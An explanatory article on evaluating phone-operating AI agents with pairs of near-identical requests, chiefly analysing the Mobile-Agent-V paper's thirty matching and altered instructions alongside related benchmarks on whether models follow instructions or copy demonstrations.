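# Testing mobile agents with near-identical instructions: requests that match a demonstration and requests that differ slightly from it

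## What the test is and what it is meant to show

A mobile agent is an AI system that carries out spoken or written requests by reading a phone's screen and tapping, scrolling and typing. Some mobile agents also receive a demonstration, which is a video or list of steps showing how to do a task correctly. Suppose the video shows a person dialling 123. One user then asks the agent to dial 123, and another asks it to dial 321. The app, the keypad and nearly all of the steps are the same for both requests, so an agent that only replays the video will dial the right number for the first user and the wrong one for the second. Comparing the two results tests whether the agent acts on the request or repeats the demonstration.

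The pair of instructions comes from *Mobile-Agent-V* (2025), by Wang, Xu and colleagues, who built an agent guided by screen recordings. Phone agents are now available to ordinary users. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes a beta feature that books rides, orders food and fills grocery carts on recent Pixel and Samsung phones. Google warns that the feature may follow instructions incorrectly, tap the wrong item or put the wrong quantity in a cart. An agent that confuses near-identical requests would make similar mistakes.

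### How a mobile agent works

The model inside a mobile agent proposes actions, and an ordinary program carries them out. In the cycle described in Google's developer documentation for its Computer Use tool, the program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as a click at a particular point. The program performs the action on the device, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. This repeats until the task ends.

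Inputs and outputs vary between agents. *GUI-CC* (2026) prompts an Android agent with the request, a history of past actions and the current screenshot. The model must pick one of ten actions: tap, long press, scroll, type, go home, go back, open an app, wait, answer or terminate. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) also gives the model a second copy of the screenshot with numbered boxes around some elements, so it can name a box instead of estimating a position in pixels. In both designs, the model decides when to end the run, and the run fails if it declares the task complete too early, even if every tap so far was correct.

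A demonstration adds two more inputs. In slightly simplified notation, Wang and colleagues write the choice of the i-th action as

$$O_i = Da(V_i, I_v, D_i, I_u, \{O_1, \dots, O_{i-1}\})$$

Here $Da$ is the model that decides, $V_i$ is a few frames from the video, and $I_v$ is the instruction carried out in the video. $D_i$ is the current screenshot, $I_u$ is the user's instruction, and the last term is the list of earlier actions. The output $O_i$ is a click, a scroll, typed text, back, home or done. In the example, the model receives both $I_v$, "dial 123", and $I_u$, "dial 321".

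For most of the run, the difference has no effect. The agent opens the Phone app and brings up the keypad, as in the video. Then the video shows a press on 1 but the request requires 3, so the agent must follow one or the other. If it taps the digits one at a time, it faces the same conflict at the last digit but not at the middle one, which is 2 in both numbers.

### Matching and altered instructions

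A matching instruction asks for the demonstrated task. An altered instruction changes a detail of that task so that repeating the demonstration would not fulfil the request. An instruction pair is two near-identical requests that call for different actions or end states, usually one matching and one altered.

Wang and colleagues call the two kinds of instruction "video-aligned" and "video-misaligned". In writing on AI safety, a misaligned system usually has goals that its developers or users did not want. Here, "misaligned" means only that the user's instruction differs from the one the video fulfils, and does not imply bad intentions on the part of the user or the agent. For example, an agent that correctly dials 321 has done well on a video-misaligned instruction.

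The copying baseline is the score a hypothetical agent would get by repeating the demonstration whatever the user asks. If half the test's instructions match the demonstration and half are altered, an agent that copies perfectly gets every matching instruction right and every altered one wrong, so it scores 50%. An agent that scores near 50% overall could therefore be ignoring the instructions.

### Why the agent has to get both right

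An agent that dials 123 after a video demonstration of dialing 123 may have read the request, or it may have ignored the request and followed the video. The call log would look the same. Adding more requests that match the demonstration does not help distinguish the two, because the agent would be expected to succeed on all of them in both cases.

Robotics researchers have run into this problem with LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects shifted slightly, and many models succeed on over 90% of them. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx". The robot still made nearly the same movements and went for the salad dressing. A model can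 therefore score above 90% while hardly using the instruction.

Changing only $I_u$, while keeping the video, phone and starting screen fixed, separates the two explanations. An agent whose actions do not depend on $I_u$ will behave the same way in both runs, apart from chance, so if the two requests call for different outcomes, it can get both right only by chance. Suppose the requests are to dial 123 and 321, and such an agent dials these numbers with probabilities $p$ and $q$. It gets two independent runs right with probability $pq$, which is at most 1/4 because $p + q$ is at most 1. For phone numbers $q$ is close to zero, but it may not be for a setting that is either on or off, in which case one pair of runs proves little.

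*GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) applies the same reasoning to still screenshots. The two instructions in each pair share a screenshot but differ in one relation, such as "left" or "right", so the correct target is a different element for each. A model that always clicks the most central element gets one instruction right and the other wrong, so it scores zero for the pair.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave robot models new, feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, did the new task in 0.4% of trials and the old training task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the best of the three main models, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. Both models score about 97% on the standard test. The results show that a model can score nearly perfectly on familiar instructions and still usually repeat the old task when given a new one. They don't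 estimate how often mobile agents copy a demonstration, because the robot models learned the old task in training, whereas a mobile agent receives its demonstration with the request.

### Conditions for the inference

Both runs must begin from the same state. If the first run leaves 123 in the dialling field, an agent that correctly taps 3, 2 and 1 in the second run will produce 123321, and the tester will wrongly blame the agent. On/off settings need even more care, because the effect of a tap depends on whether the setting was already on.

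A change in wording must also change the correct outcome. "Dial 123" and "open the keypad and dial 123" are worded differently, but the actions in the video fulfil both, so an agent that just copies the video passes both.

The agent must also know enough to do either task, because otherwise it may fail for reasons that have little to do with the wording of the request. In Jahin and Parvez's tests of nineteen models, most failures came from not finding the candidate elements, rather than from misunderstanding words such as "left" and "above". The strongest model clicked the right element only about 32% of the time, but on 60–92% of items, depending on the model, the click landed on neither of the two candidates. When a click did land on one of them, it was the right one 82–90% of the time for four of the seven relations, though for containment and occlusion the choice was no better than chance.

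A phone agent may fail on an altered instruction because it cannot work out what to do, rather than because it is copying the demonstration. In a robot experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) swapped the instructions given to π0.5. It obeyed the new instruction in 28% of episodes, and in 42% it completed neither the new task nor the old one. Telling these cases apart requires checking what the agent did. Wang and colleagues reduce the risk that the agent cannot do the altered task by keeping the logic of the video's operations and changing only the specific actions, so the video should still teach most of what the agent needs. That works well for 321, which requires no skill that 123 did not. It is less certain to work for requests that lead to a different menu.

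### A changed meaning and a changed wording

How similar two instructions look is a poor guide to whether an agent should act differently on them. "Call 123 for me" is a paraphrase of "dial 123", so the agent should do the same thing for both. "Dial 321" is worded more like "dial 123", but the agent should call a different number.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this distinction into two types of test for language software. In an invariance test, the tester edits the input in a way that should not change the output, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet when the software is judging the tweet's mood. In a directional expectation test, the edit should change the output in a known way. They also ran simpler checks on hand-built examples. One model for spotting duplicate questions had 91.1% accuracy on the standard data but failed 98% of the time on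 pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and the same question with "before".

Zhou and colleagues formally describe a task as a triple $(l, e, G)$, where $l$ is an instruction, $e$ is an environment, and $G$ is a rule that decides whether the final state counts as success. A paraphrase changes $l$ but not $G$, while an altered instruction, in the sense used here, changes both $l$ and $G$ but not $e$.

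Each test can miss a failure that the other detects. An agent that ignores its requests passes every paraphrase test, because rewording cannot affect it. Zhou and colleagues suspect something like this in their robot models, and attribute much of the apparent stability under reworded instructions to overfitting. An agent that drops the demonstration whenever $I_u$ and $I_v$ are not the same string could do well on altered instructions but fail on a paraphrase such as "call 123 for me". Wang and colleagues describe their split as a test of robustness to "linguistic variations", a label that fits paraphrases better than it fits the difference between 123 and 321. Their matching instructions repeat the video's wording, so the experiment does not test paraphrases.

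### Earlier tests of the same kind

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two words that differ in a single sound and in meaning, to find out which differences in sound distinguish words in a language. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to tests of language models. Experts made small edits by hand to items from ten existing test sets, typically changing the right answer. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right.

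Scores fell on all ten datasets. On a reading-comprehension test called DROP, the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it was consistent on 39% of the sets. The closest parallel to copying came from a program that parses sentences. The phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser was consistent on only 17.3% of such sets, and Gardner and colleagues concluded that it almost always chose the same attachment regardless of the phrase. On the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, they did about as well on edited items as on originals, with a largest drop of 6.8 points, so the edited items were not simply harder.

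Gardner and colleagues also note that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power", meaning they can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out, because nobody can try every nearby variation. The same limit applies to tests on phones. An agent that dials both numbers correctly has used the digits in the request, but testing whether it can tell a blacklist from a whitelist requires another pair of instructions.

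A second line of work leaves out the instruction. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) studied agents that follow written directions through images of real homes. They trained one version normally and another with zeros in place of the directions. In houses familiar from training, the normal agent reached its destination 38.6% of the time, and the agent without directions reached it 30.6% of the time. An agent could therefore achieve most of the normal agent's success rate without any directions. Thomason and colleagues recommended that researchers routinely report such baselines.

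Fang and colleagues ran a recent version on robots, removing the instruction only at test time. Average success on LIBERO was still 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, 51.7% for π0.5 and 18.5% for a third model, π0. But no model got above about 10% on a group of tasks that all share one scene, where only the instruction reveals the goal. Xie and Alanwar also found that a single trained model can depend on the instruction in one setting and disregard it in another. After they swapped instructions, the model did the requested task 98% of the time in a scene where only the instruction identified the task, but never where the layout was enough to identify it.

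A tester can run the same check on a phone agent by removing the request, keeping the demonstration, and counting how often the agent still completes the demonstrated task. This gives a measured count to compare with the hypothetical copying baseline. The result is harder to interpret than the result of altering the instruction, because an agent given a video of someone dialling 123 and no request might reasonably guess that the user wants 123, yet still be able to dial 321 when asked.

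## The original experiment: Mobile-Agent-V and its thirty instruction pairs

Wang and colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong University and Alibaba built Mobile-Agent-V because AI models knew too little about particular phones. Agents of early 2025 struggled with tasks such as turning off location recording in the camera, even after a long search through the menus. Training data rarely covers such settings, and app updates soon make that data out of date. Someone who knows the phone could write down the steps in about five minutes per task, but recording the screen while doing the task took less than a minute.

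Most of the work therefore concerns whether a video helps an agent do the task it shows. The comparison of matching and altered instructions takes up one paragraph and one chart, and appears in both versions of the paper, from February and May 2025. Both versions use the same system and the same thirty instruction pairs, but they compare Mobile-Agent-V with different agents.

### From a recording to four frames

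Every agent in the experiment ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received still images rather than video. A program sampled the recording at regular intervals, then dropped frames that looked nearly the same as the next one and frames that came too soon after another. The remaining frames were the keyframes.

The program compares two frames by converting both to grey, subtracting one from the other and computing the share of pixels that differ. Wang and colleagues call the result a similarity score, although it rises as the frames become less alike. They set the threshold at 0.3 for the Settings app, where they wanted to keep more frames, and at 0.5 for the Weather app, where they wanted fewer. These values make sense if the program keeps a frame only when its score is above the threshold.

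A threshold of 0.3 could be a problem for on/off tasks. Flipping a switch changes only a small part of the screen, so the frames before and after may differ in far fewer than 30% of their pixels. The program might then keep only one of them, and the model's input would show how to reach the switch but not which way it moved. Video compression noise might prevent this, since even a tiny difference in a pixel counts. Keyframes picked by hand gave slightly better results overall, but the published comparison does not report matching and altered instructions separately.

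The model receives only a few consecutive keyframes at a time, in a sliding window that starts at the beginning of the video and moves forward as the task proceeds. In principle two frames would be enough, one from before the next action and one from after it, but a wider window gives some protection against badly chosen keyframes. Wang and colleagues used four. A fifth frame improved results little and cost more, and some scores fell with still larger windows, probably because the extra frames were irrelevant to the next action. The program joins the four frames into one image, numbers them, and labels the last frame of the video as the end state.

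### Three agents in a loop

In each round, Mobile-Agent-V sends GPT-4o three different prompts. Wang and colleagues refer to the model with each prompt as an agent. All three agents receive the current window $V_i$, the task in the video ($I_v$) and the task the user wants ($I_u$).

1. The decision agent also gets the phone's current screen, $D_i$, and the list of earlier actions. It proposes the next action, $O_i$.
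2. The deep-reflection agent gets the same screen and the proposed action. It works out which point in the video the phone has reached, checks the proposal against what happens there in the video, and either approves it or replaces it. The program performs the result, $RO_i$, on the phone.
3. The video agent gets the screenshots from before and after the action. It picks the keyframe that corresponds to the phone's new state, which determines where the next window starts, $S_{i+1}$.

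In symbols, the second and third steps are

$$RO_i = Ra(V_i, I_v, D_i, I_u, O_i)$$

$$S_{i+1} = Va(V_i, I_v, \{D_i, D_{i+1}\}, I_u)$$

The deep-reflection agent makes the final check on each tap, so if it replaces a correct action with a wrong one, the program performs the wrong one. It cannot correct a premature "done", because when the decision agent chooses "done", the program leaves the loop before the deep-reflection agent runs.

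### An illustration: "dial 321" in the loop

The run below is hypothetical, worked out from the published prompts and algorithm. Suppose the video of someone dialling 123 yields six keyframes: the home screen, the empty keypad, the keypad showing 1, then 12, then 123, and the call screen. The user asks the agent to dial 321.

The window holds keyframes 1 to 4. To open the keypad, the decision agent proposes tapping the Phone icon. The deep-reflection agent approves the tap because the video shows the same step. The video agent then matches the phone's screen to keyframe 2, which shows the empty keypad.

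Keyframe 3 shows a 1 in the dialling field. The decision agent reads $I_u$ and proposes tapping 3 as the first digit. The deep-reflection agent must then judge whether this tap conforms to the path in the video. The tap conforms if the agent takes the path to be "enter the digits of the wanted number". But if the agent takes the path to be "press 1", it should replace the tap with a tap on 1. The program would then press 1, and the run would fail unless the agent later noticed and deleted the digit.

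Suppose the tap on 3 went through. The video agent must now identify which keyframe matches the phone's screen, but no keyframe shows a 3 alone in the field. By analogy, the answer is keyframe 3, because one digit has been entered. A literal comparison gives 0, the error code, and the video agent must then explain what went wrong and decide whether to go back a page, which would undo correct work.

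The last digit raises the same problems as the first. After the call starts, the decision agent has to recognise that a call to 321 completes the task, even though the video ends with a call to 123.

The agent could also type "321" in a single action, which would leave one conflict with the video instead of two.

### Prompts that favour the video

Wang and colleagues describe the user's task in the decision agent's prompt as new but related to the one in the recording. They then tell the model to refer to the video's operation path more than to its own experience, because the model may make mistakes. The sentence with this instruction appears twice in the prompt for the first action.

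Read literally, the sentence gives the video priority over the model's habits, not over the user's request. An agent could obey it fully by taking the route from the video and the digits from the request. Altered requests that need a different route are harder. For example, one video shows a person adding a number to the blacklist, and the altered request is to add another number to the whitelist. The video doesn't show where the whitelist is, so the agent has to find it on the screen or guess from experience with other phones, and the prompt discourages relying on that experience.

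The deep-reflection agent's prompt puts still more weight on the video. It contains both $I_v$ and $I_u$, but the agent has to judge whether the proposed action conforms to the operation path in the video. The last of the prompt's three reasoning steps is to complete the current step "according to the operation in the video". Unlike the other two prompts, it includes no reminder that the user's task may differ from the one in the video. In the February version, Wang and colleagues describe this agent's purpose as "strict adherence to the demonstrated operations".

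This check makes sense for a matching instruction, since an action that departs from the video is usually a mistake. In the paper's worked example of this case, the decision agent skipped a step that confirms a contact, and the deep-reflection agent restored it after comparing the phone with the video. For an altered instruction, the same check helps until the two tasks diverge. After that, the correct action departs from the video, and a strict check would reverse it.

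The video agent's prompt allows the requested task to differ from the one in the video, but it treats any screen that is absent from the video as an error. For example, one video shows someone turning on call recording, and the altered request is to view all call recordings. If the recordings are listed on a separate screen, the video agent could report an error even though the agent had reached the right screen.

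So there is good reason to suspect that the prompts pull altered requests back towards the demonstrated task, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. They ran Mobile-Agent-V with and without the deep-reflection agent and found that it improved performance, slightly where success was already high and more on complex tasks, especially in the share of correct decisions. However, they broke these results down by difficulty and not by whether the instruction matched the video, so performance could have improved on average while falling on altered instructions. Running both kinds of instruction with and without that agent would test this. If the agent pulls requests back, removing it should help with altered instructions even if it hurts with matching ones. Wang and colleagues also didn't report a run without the sentence that favours the video.

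Later systems use demonstrations more loosely. *UI-Mate* (2026), a system for desktop computers, converts the recording into short subtasks, each with a goal and a way to check that it is complete. The agent gets a summary of these subtasks, without the individual clicks or their coordinates, and must choose its actions based on the live screen. The recording may show the same task or a related one. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) also turns recordings into general procedures, so that they remain useful when details of the task change. Such a system might turn a video of someone dialling 123 into "open the keypad, enter the number, call", which leaves out the specific digits, so a checking agent could not enforce them.

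### Thirty tasks on one phone

In the May version, Wang and colleagues named their benchmark Mobile-Knowledge. It covers ten apps on a OnePlus 7 Pro: phone, messages, settings, photos, phone manager, recorder, files, clock, weather and calendar. Each app has one basic, one normal and one advanced task. For each of these thirty tasks, the researchers recorded a video of the best route and wrote one altered instruction.

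The three levels reflect how much knowledge of the phone a task requires. In the settings app, the basic task is to turn off auto brightness, which most models can already find. The normal task is to turn off the network speed display in the status bar. The request mentions the status bar, but the agent still has to look for the exact entry. The advanced task is to turn on three-finger screenshots, an option in a third-level menu that an agent is unlikely to find without help. The altered versions ask the agent to turn auto brightness on, to turn off the NFC display in the status bar, and to turn on "three-finger touch and hold".

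The researchers recorded the videos with the phone's own screen recorder, performing one action every one or two seconds, and did not edit them. During the tests, a computer operated the phone through the Android Debug Bridge, a standard tool for controlling Android devices. An agent had at most 10 steps for a basic task, 15 for a normal one and 20 for an advanced one. It failed if it reached the limit without finishing, or if it continued with needless actions after finishing. An agent that fulfilled an altered request and then went back to following the video would therefore fail.

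Wang and colleagues measured four things:

- success rate, the share of instructions that the agent carries out completely
- completion rate, the share of steps completed
- decision accuracy, the share of the agent's decisions that are correct
- the number of steps

For altered instructions, the success rate is the most informative of these. In the dialling example, the right actions are to open the keypad, press 3, 2 and 1, and call. An agent that dials 123 gets the keypad, the middle digit and the call button right, so its completion rate could be 60% (three steps out of five) even though it called the wrong number.

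On basic tasks with matching videos, Mobile-Agent-V succeeded every time with a decision accuracy of 97.8%, so it completed at least one task despite making a wrong decision.

### Results when the video matched the request

With matching instructions, Mobile-Agent-V succeeded on 100% of basic tasks, 90% of normal tasks and 70% of advanced tasks, or 86.7% overall. Each level had ten tasks, so each failure lowered that level's score by ten points.

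The table gives success rates in percent. The overall figures for February are averages of the three levels.

| Agent | Basic (Feb.) | Normal (Feb.) | Advanced (Feb.) | Overall (Feb.) | Overall (May) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppAgent-v1 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| AppAgent-v2 | – | – | – | – | 60.0 |
| Mobile-Agent-v1 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 90 | 60 | 20 | 56.7 | 56.6 |
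| Agent-S2 | – | – | – | – | 63.3 |
| Mobile-Agent-V, video | 100 | 90 | 70 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Mobile-Agent-V, expert's written steps | 100 | 100 | 70 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Mobile-Agent-V's advantage over the other agents grows with difficulty. The best of the February baselines was ten points behind on basic tasks and fifty points behind on advanced tasks. Mobile-Agent-V also needed fewer steps on advanced tasks, averaging 10.9 compared with at least 18.6 for the others. One would expect this if the other agents were searching for settings that the video had shown to Mobile-Agent-V.

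In the May abstract, Wang and colleagues report a 36% improvement. That is close to the relative gain in success rate over Agent-S2, the best of the other agents, and the absolute gain is 23.4 percentage points.

It is hard to tell how much of this lead comes from the video. In the February version, Wang and colleagues mentioned written steps only for a variant of Mobile-Agent-V, but in the May version they stated that all the other agents received written knowledge for each task. Yet the success rates and average numbers of steps for Mobile-Agent-v1 and Mobile-Agent-v2 are the same in both versions, apart from rounding. The completion rate of Mobile-Agent-v2 is lower in May, at 59.8% compared with an average of about 72% in February. Written steps should have helped on tasks that depend on knowing the phone, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why they didn't.

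One comparison in the May version is easier to interpret because it varies only the kind of help. The success rate rose from 33.3% with no knowledge supplied to 70% with steps that a novice wrote in a minute, 86.7% with a video that took 0.7 minutes on average, and 90% with steps that an expert wrote in five minutes. The gap between the video and the expert's text is one task in thirty. Since Mobile-Agent-V did at least as well with the expert's text as with video, its lead over other agents that had written steps probably comes more from the rest of its design than from the video.

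### Results when the request differed from the video

Wang and colleagues report the results for altered instructions in a bar chart. Performance on basic tasks stayed stable, but success rate and decision accuracy both fell on normal and advanced tasks. They call these declines "more significant" in the February text. The researchers do not state the size of the drop in the text. They judge that the system still completed tasks competently and conclude that it can generalise beyond the exact task in the video.

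That conclusion is reasonable for a system that often succeeded on altered requests, but the stable results on basic tasks are weaker evidence than they appear, because an agent can do those tasks without a video. The February baselines succeeded on 80–90% of them, and Wang and colleagues chose auto brightness as an example of a setting that most models can find. So an agent that turns auto brightness on after a video of someone turning it off may have learned nothing from the video.

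The agent may even have copied the video. Six of the ten basic edits only reverse a setting, and the same tap turns a toggle on or off. If auto brightness starts off, an agent that repeats the taps from the "turn off" video will turn it on, as the altered request requires. The paper doesn't give the starting positions, so success on one of these six tasks doesn't show that the agent used the changed wording.

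Most of the normal and advanced edits change more than a direction. The video about changing a recording's audio format is paired with a request to turn on cloud recording, and the video about calendar meeting reminders is paired with a request to turn on a fixed time zone. Copying the video tap for tap would fail on these whatever the starting state. The drop could therefore come from copying or from not finding the setting, and Wang and colleagues do not report what the agent did in the failed runs. A failed run that turned on meeting reminders instead of a fixed time zone, for example, would suggest copying.

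The difficulty levels don't settle this either, because they describe the task in the video, not necessarily the altered request. In the calendar app, turning on the fixed time zone is both the matching request at the basic level and the altered request at the normal level, where the video shows a different task. Comparing the agent's runs with each video would isolate the effect of the video fairly well, but the paper reports only averages for each level.

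The experiment lacks two other comparisons. Wang and colleagues gave the altered instructions only to Mobile-Agent-V, so we can't tell whether the performance of agents with written steps would have dropped as much. They also did not report how Mobile-Agent-V performs on altered instructions without a video, so we can't tell whether a video of a slightly different task helps the agent, makes no difference, or misleads it.

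The paper's main text describes the experiment as a test of generalising from a video. That description fits better than the appendix's label, "linguistic variations", which implies that every drop in performance is a failure to cope with wording. The agent could also fail when it has understood the request.

### One video for many tasks

The May version includes a second test, AndroidWorld-Knowledge, in which most requests differ substantially from the video. Wang and colleagues took 48 tasks in five apps from AndroidWorld, an existing test environment for Android agents. The apps handle expenses, notes, recipes, sports records and to-do lists. For each app, Mobile-Agent-V received a video of only the simplest task, and the other agents received written steps for that task. The remaining tasks include adding several expenses, deleting duplicate recipes and merging notes.

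Mobile-Agent-V succeeded on 31.3% of the tasks (15 tasks). The best of the other agents, AppAgent-v2 and Agent-S2, each succeeded on 18.9% (about 9 tasks).

Mobile-Agent-V must have done at least some tasks that no video demonstrated. It completed 31.3% of the 48 tasks, but only five of them have their own video, so an agent that just replayed the videos would be expected to complete at most five, or 10.4%. It is less clear how much the videos helped with the other tasks, because Wang and colleagues did not report a run without them. The other agents also differ from Mobile-Agent-V in more than the form of their guidance, as they do on Mobile-Knowledge.

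The results also provide little evidence of how well an agent handles near-identical requests. An agent that watches someone add one expense and then has to add three must extend the procedure, and the word "three" is hard to miss. The same agent could still fail to notice one changed word in an otherwise familiar request, such as when the demonstration adds a number to the blacklist and the request is to use the whitelist.

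### The age of the results

All these figures are for GPT-4o in the first half of 2025. The developers released Mobile-Agent-v3, built on their own GUI-Owl models, in August 2025, according to the AI Agent Index's *Mobile-Agent* entry. Benchmarks such as *ICLWorld* (2026) now test how agents on computers and robots learn from material supplied with a task. Much stronger models are available in late 2026, so the 2025 success rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent would dial the wrong number.

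## Choosing what to change in the instruction

Wang and colleagues wrote thirty pairs of requests. In some pairs the two requests differ by a single word, and in others they share little beyond the app. An agent could handle one kind of edit and not the other, so an average score over all thirty pairs is hard to interpret.

Wang and colleagues list the pairs by app and difficulty. Sorting them by what the edit changes gives six classes:

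- on/off flip: the same setting, but the opposite state
- value: only the digits or text that the agent has to enter
- neighbouring target: the same kind of action on a different item, which the agent picks on the screen
- operation: a different action on the same item
- added requirement: the original request plus something more
- different feature: a different action on a different item

A few pairs fit two classes. Three of them change both an entered value and a target, such as the pair that changes the phone number and replaces the blacklist with the whitelist. These count as neighbouring targets here because a new target can change the route, unlike a new number. Cleaning up WhatsApp's storage instead of QQ's also counts as a neighbouring target, since the agent presumably picks the app from a list. "Start recording" and "stop recording" count as a change of operation rather than a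 flip because they start and end an activity without leaving a setting changed.

| Class | Example | Basic | Normal | Advanced | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On/off flip | Turn auto brightness off → on | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Value | Create a tag named "test" → "mobile" | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Neighbouring target | Turn off network speed display → NFC display | 1 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| Operation | Clear → restore recently deleted photos | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
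| Added requirement | Automatic call for help → the same with countdown sound | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Different feature | Change audio format → turn on cloud recording | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### What repeating the demonstration would do

The paper doesn't give the route for each task, so the comparison below relies on the wording of the requests and the usual layout of such apps.

When the instruction changes only from "turn on" to "turn off", or the reverse, the whole route to the switch stays valid, and the agent only has to decide whether to tap it. Repeating the actions in the video may give the right result, depending on how the switch was set at the start. Most mistakes would be small and easy to reverse, such as leaving a rain reminder on, although leaving shared albums on against the user's wishes could matter more.

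When only a value changes, every screen in the video still applies, but the agent has to enter a different value. An agent that repeats the video fails regardless of the phone's starting state, so these pairs are easier to interpret than flips. The harm from entering the video's value depends on the app, since a user can rename a tag in seconds but can't take back a call to a stranger.

Instructions that switch to a neighbouring target vary more in how far they depart from the demonstration. To view videos instead of photos in the file app, the agent probably follows the demonstration except for one tap. To send a contact card instead of a location, it has to choose another option in the attachment menu and may then pass through screens that the demonstration doesn't show. An agent that copied the location demonstration would send the user's current location to 123456, when the user wanted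 to send a contact card to 987654.

When an edit changes the operation, the agent follows the same route but must take a different action at the end. The worst case in the set is the request to restore deleted photos, which differs from the demonstration by one word. An agent that copies the demonstration would erase the photos permanently. The different-feature edit replaces nearly the whole request, but a copying agent would only change the audio format, which the user can change back. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to the damage copying would do. A tester who cares about damage should choose pairs on that basis and run them on a phone with nothing valuable on it.

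When the instruction adds a requirement, every step in the video is still correct, but the agent has to continue after the video ends. An agent that copies the video stops too early, leaving the phone set to call for help automatically but without the countdown sound. Mobile-Agent-V might be prone to this error because its program labels the video's last frame to tell the agent where to stop. Lee, Min and colleagues (2024) saw a related error when they tested agents built on GPT-4o on *B-MoCA*, an earlier set of phone tasks. When the prompt included a few recorded examples, the agents often chose the last action of an example regardless of how far they had got in the task.

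### Dialling 321, digit by digit

An agent that taps one digit at a time has to choose between the video and the request at the first and last digits, so it could dial any of four numbers:

- 321, if it follows the request both times
- 123, if it follows the video both times
- 323, if it follows the request first and the video last
- 121, if it follows the video first and the request last

A tester can see from the number in the call log where the copying happened, which a pass or fail result would hide. An agent that types the whole number in one action will probably produce only 321 or 123.

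The number 123 is so familiar that a language model might produce it without any influence from the video. It also contains the same digits as 321, so an agent that mixes up their order could dial it by accident. Demonstrating 472 and asking for 619 avoids both problems. The two numbers differ at every position, so each digit shows which source the agent used, but the difference is also easier to notice. Asking for 473 after a demonstration of 472 is a harder test of attention, but only the last digit can reveal copying.

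An agent's mistake can also match the demonstrated value by coincidence. Lee and colleagues asked agents to enter "cos(180)" in a calculator, and the agents often stopped at "cos(18)". If the demonstration had shown cos(18), a tester would have wrongly blamed the demonstration for this error.

Long numbers also cause errors. In the same experiments, GPT-4o agents had to call a ten-digit number by tapping the keys. They never succeeded without examples and succeeded 30% of the time with them, and they often entered wrong digits. The numbers in a pair of requests should therefore have the same length. One of Wang and colleagues' pairs changes the recipient of a message from 123456 to 9876543210. If an agent taps each key and gets each digit right 98% of the time, independently, it enters six digits correctly in 89% of runs and ten digits in 82%. Its success rate would be about seven percentage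 points lower on the altered request even if it never copied anything from the demonstration.

### Edit type and difficulty

A larger problem with the thirty pairs is that the type of edit varies with task difficulty. In the table, six of the ten basic edits are on/off flips, while nine of the ten advanced edits are neighbouring targets. Mobile-Agent-V held steady on altered basic tasks and got worse on harder ones, but this could come from the difficulty of the task, the type of edit, or both. Defining the classes differently would move a few pairs but would not separate difficulty from edit type.

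A new target may also require the agent to know more than a flip does. A flip always stays on the demonstrated route, but a new target may be on a screen that the video never shows, as the whitelist probably is. The difficulty labels can't be used to correct for this difference because they describe the task in the video, not the altered request, as the fixed time zone example showed.

Writing several edits for the same video would separate the two factors. For example, the video about three-finger screenshots could be paired with "turn off three-finger screenshots" as well as the published request, "three-finger touch and hold". The demonstrated setting is equally hard to find in both cases, so if the agent handles the first request and fails the second, the level of the task can't be the reason. Not every advanced video allows a flip. The published set has only one flip at that level, about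 showing hidden files, and one pair is too few to compare with nine.

### When only the values change

Several phone benchmarks vary names, numbers and other values while keeping the rest of the request fixed. They indicate how much changing a value matters by itself, but they don't test copying in the sense used here, because their agents normally work without a demonstration of the task.

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) uses 116 templates such as "Send a text message to {phone_number} with message: {message}". A program fills the gaps with random values and sets up the phone to match. After the run, it looks in the phone's message database for the same number and text, so one checking program works for every version of the request. *AndroidWorld* reports that performance varied significantly when the conditions of a task changed, mainly because the values changed.

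A more recent measurement comes from D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Their benchmark, DigiWorld, has 15 purpose-built apps and requests such as "Send $50 to Alice". It can change the values in the request, the data stored in the app, the visual theme or the starting screen, one at a time. For each kind of change, they took pairs of set-ups that differ only in that respect and averaged the absolute difference in success rate:

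$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(c_1, c_2) \in \mathcal{P}} |\hat{p}_{c_1} - \hat{p}_{c_2}|$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs and $\hat{p}_c$ is the success rate in set-up $c$. For Claude, changing only the values moved the success rate by 18.6 points on average, compared with 17.1 for the stored data, 16.1 for the theme and 14.4 for the starting screen. Part of each figure must be chance, since two batches of runs on an identical task seldom give the same rate. Changing the values had only a slightly larger effect than changing the theme, and in the auction app the theme had the larger effect. Still, two requests from one template can evidently differ a good deal in difficulty without a demonstration, so a gap of ten or fifteen points on a single pair is weak evidence of copying.

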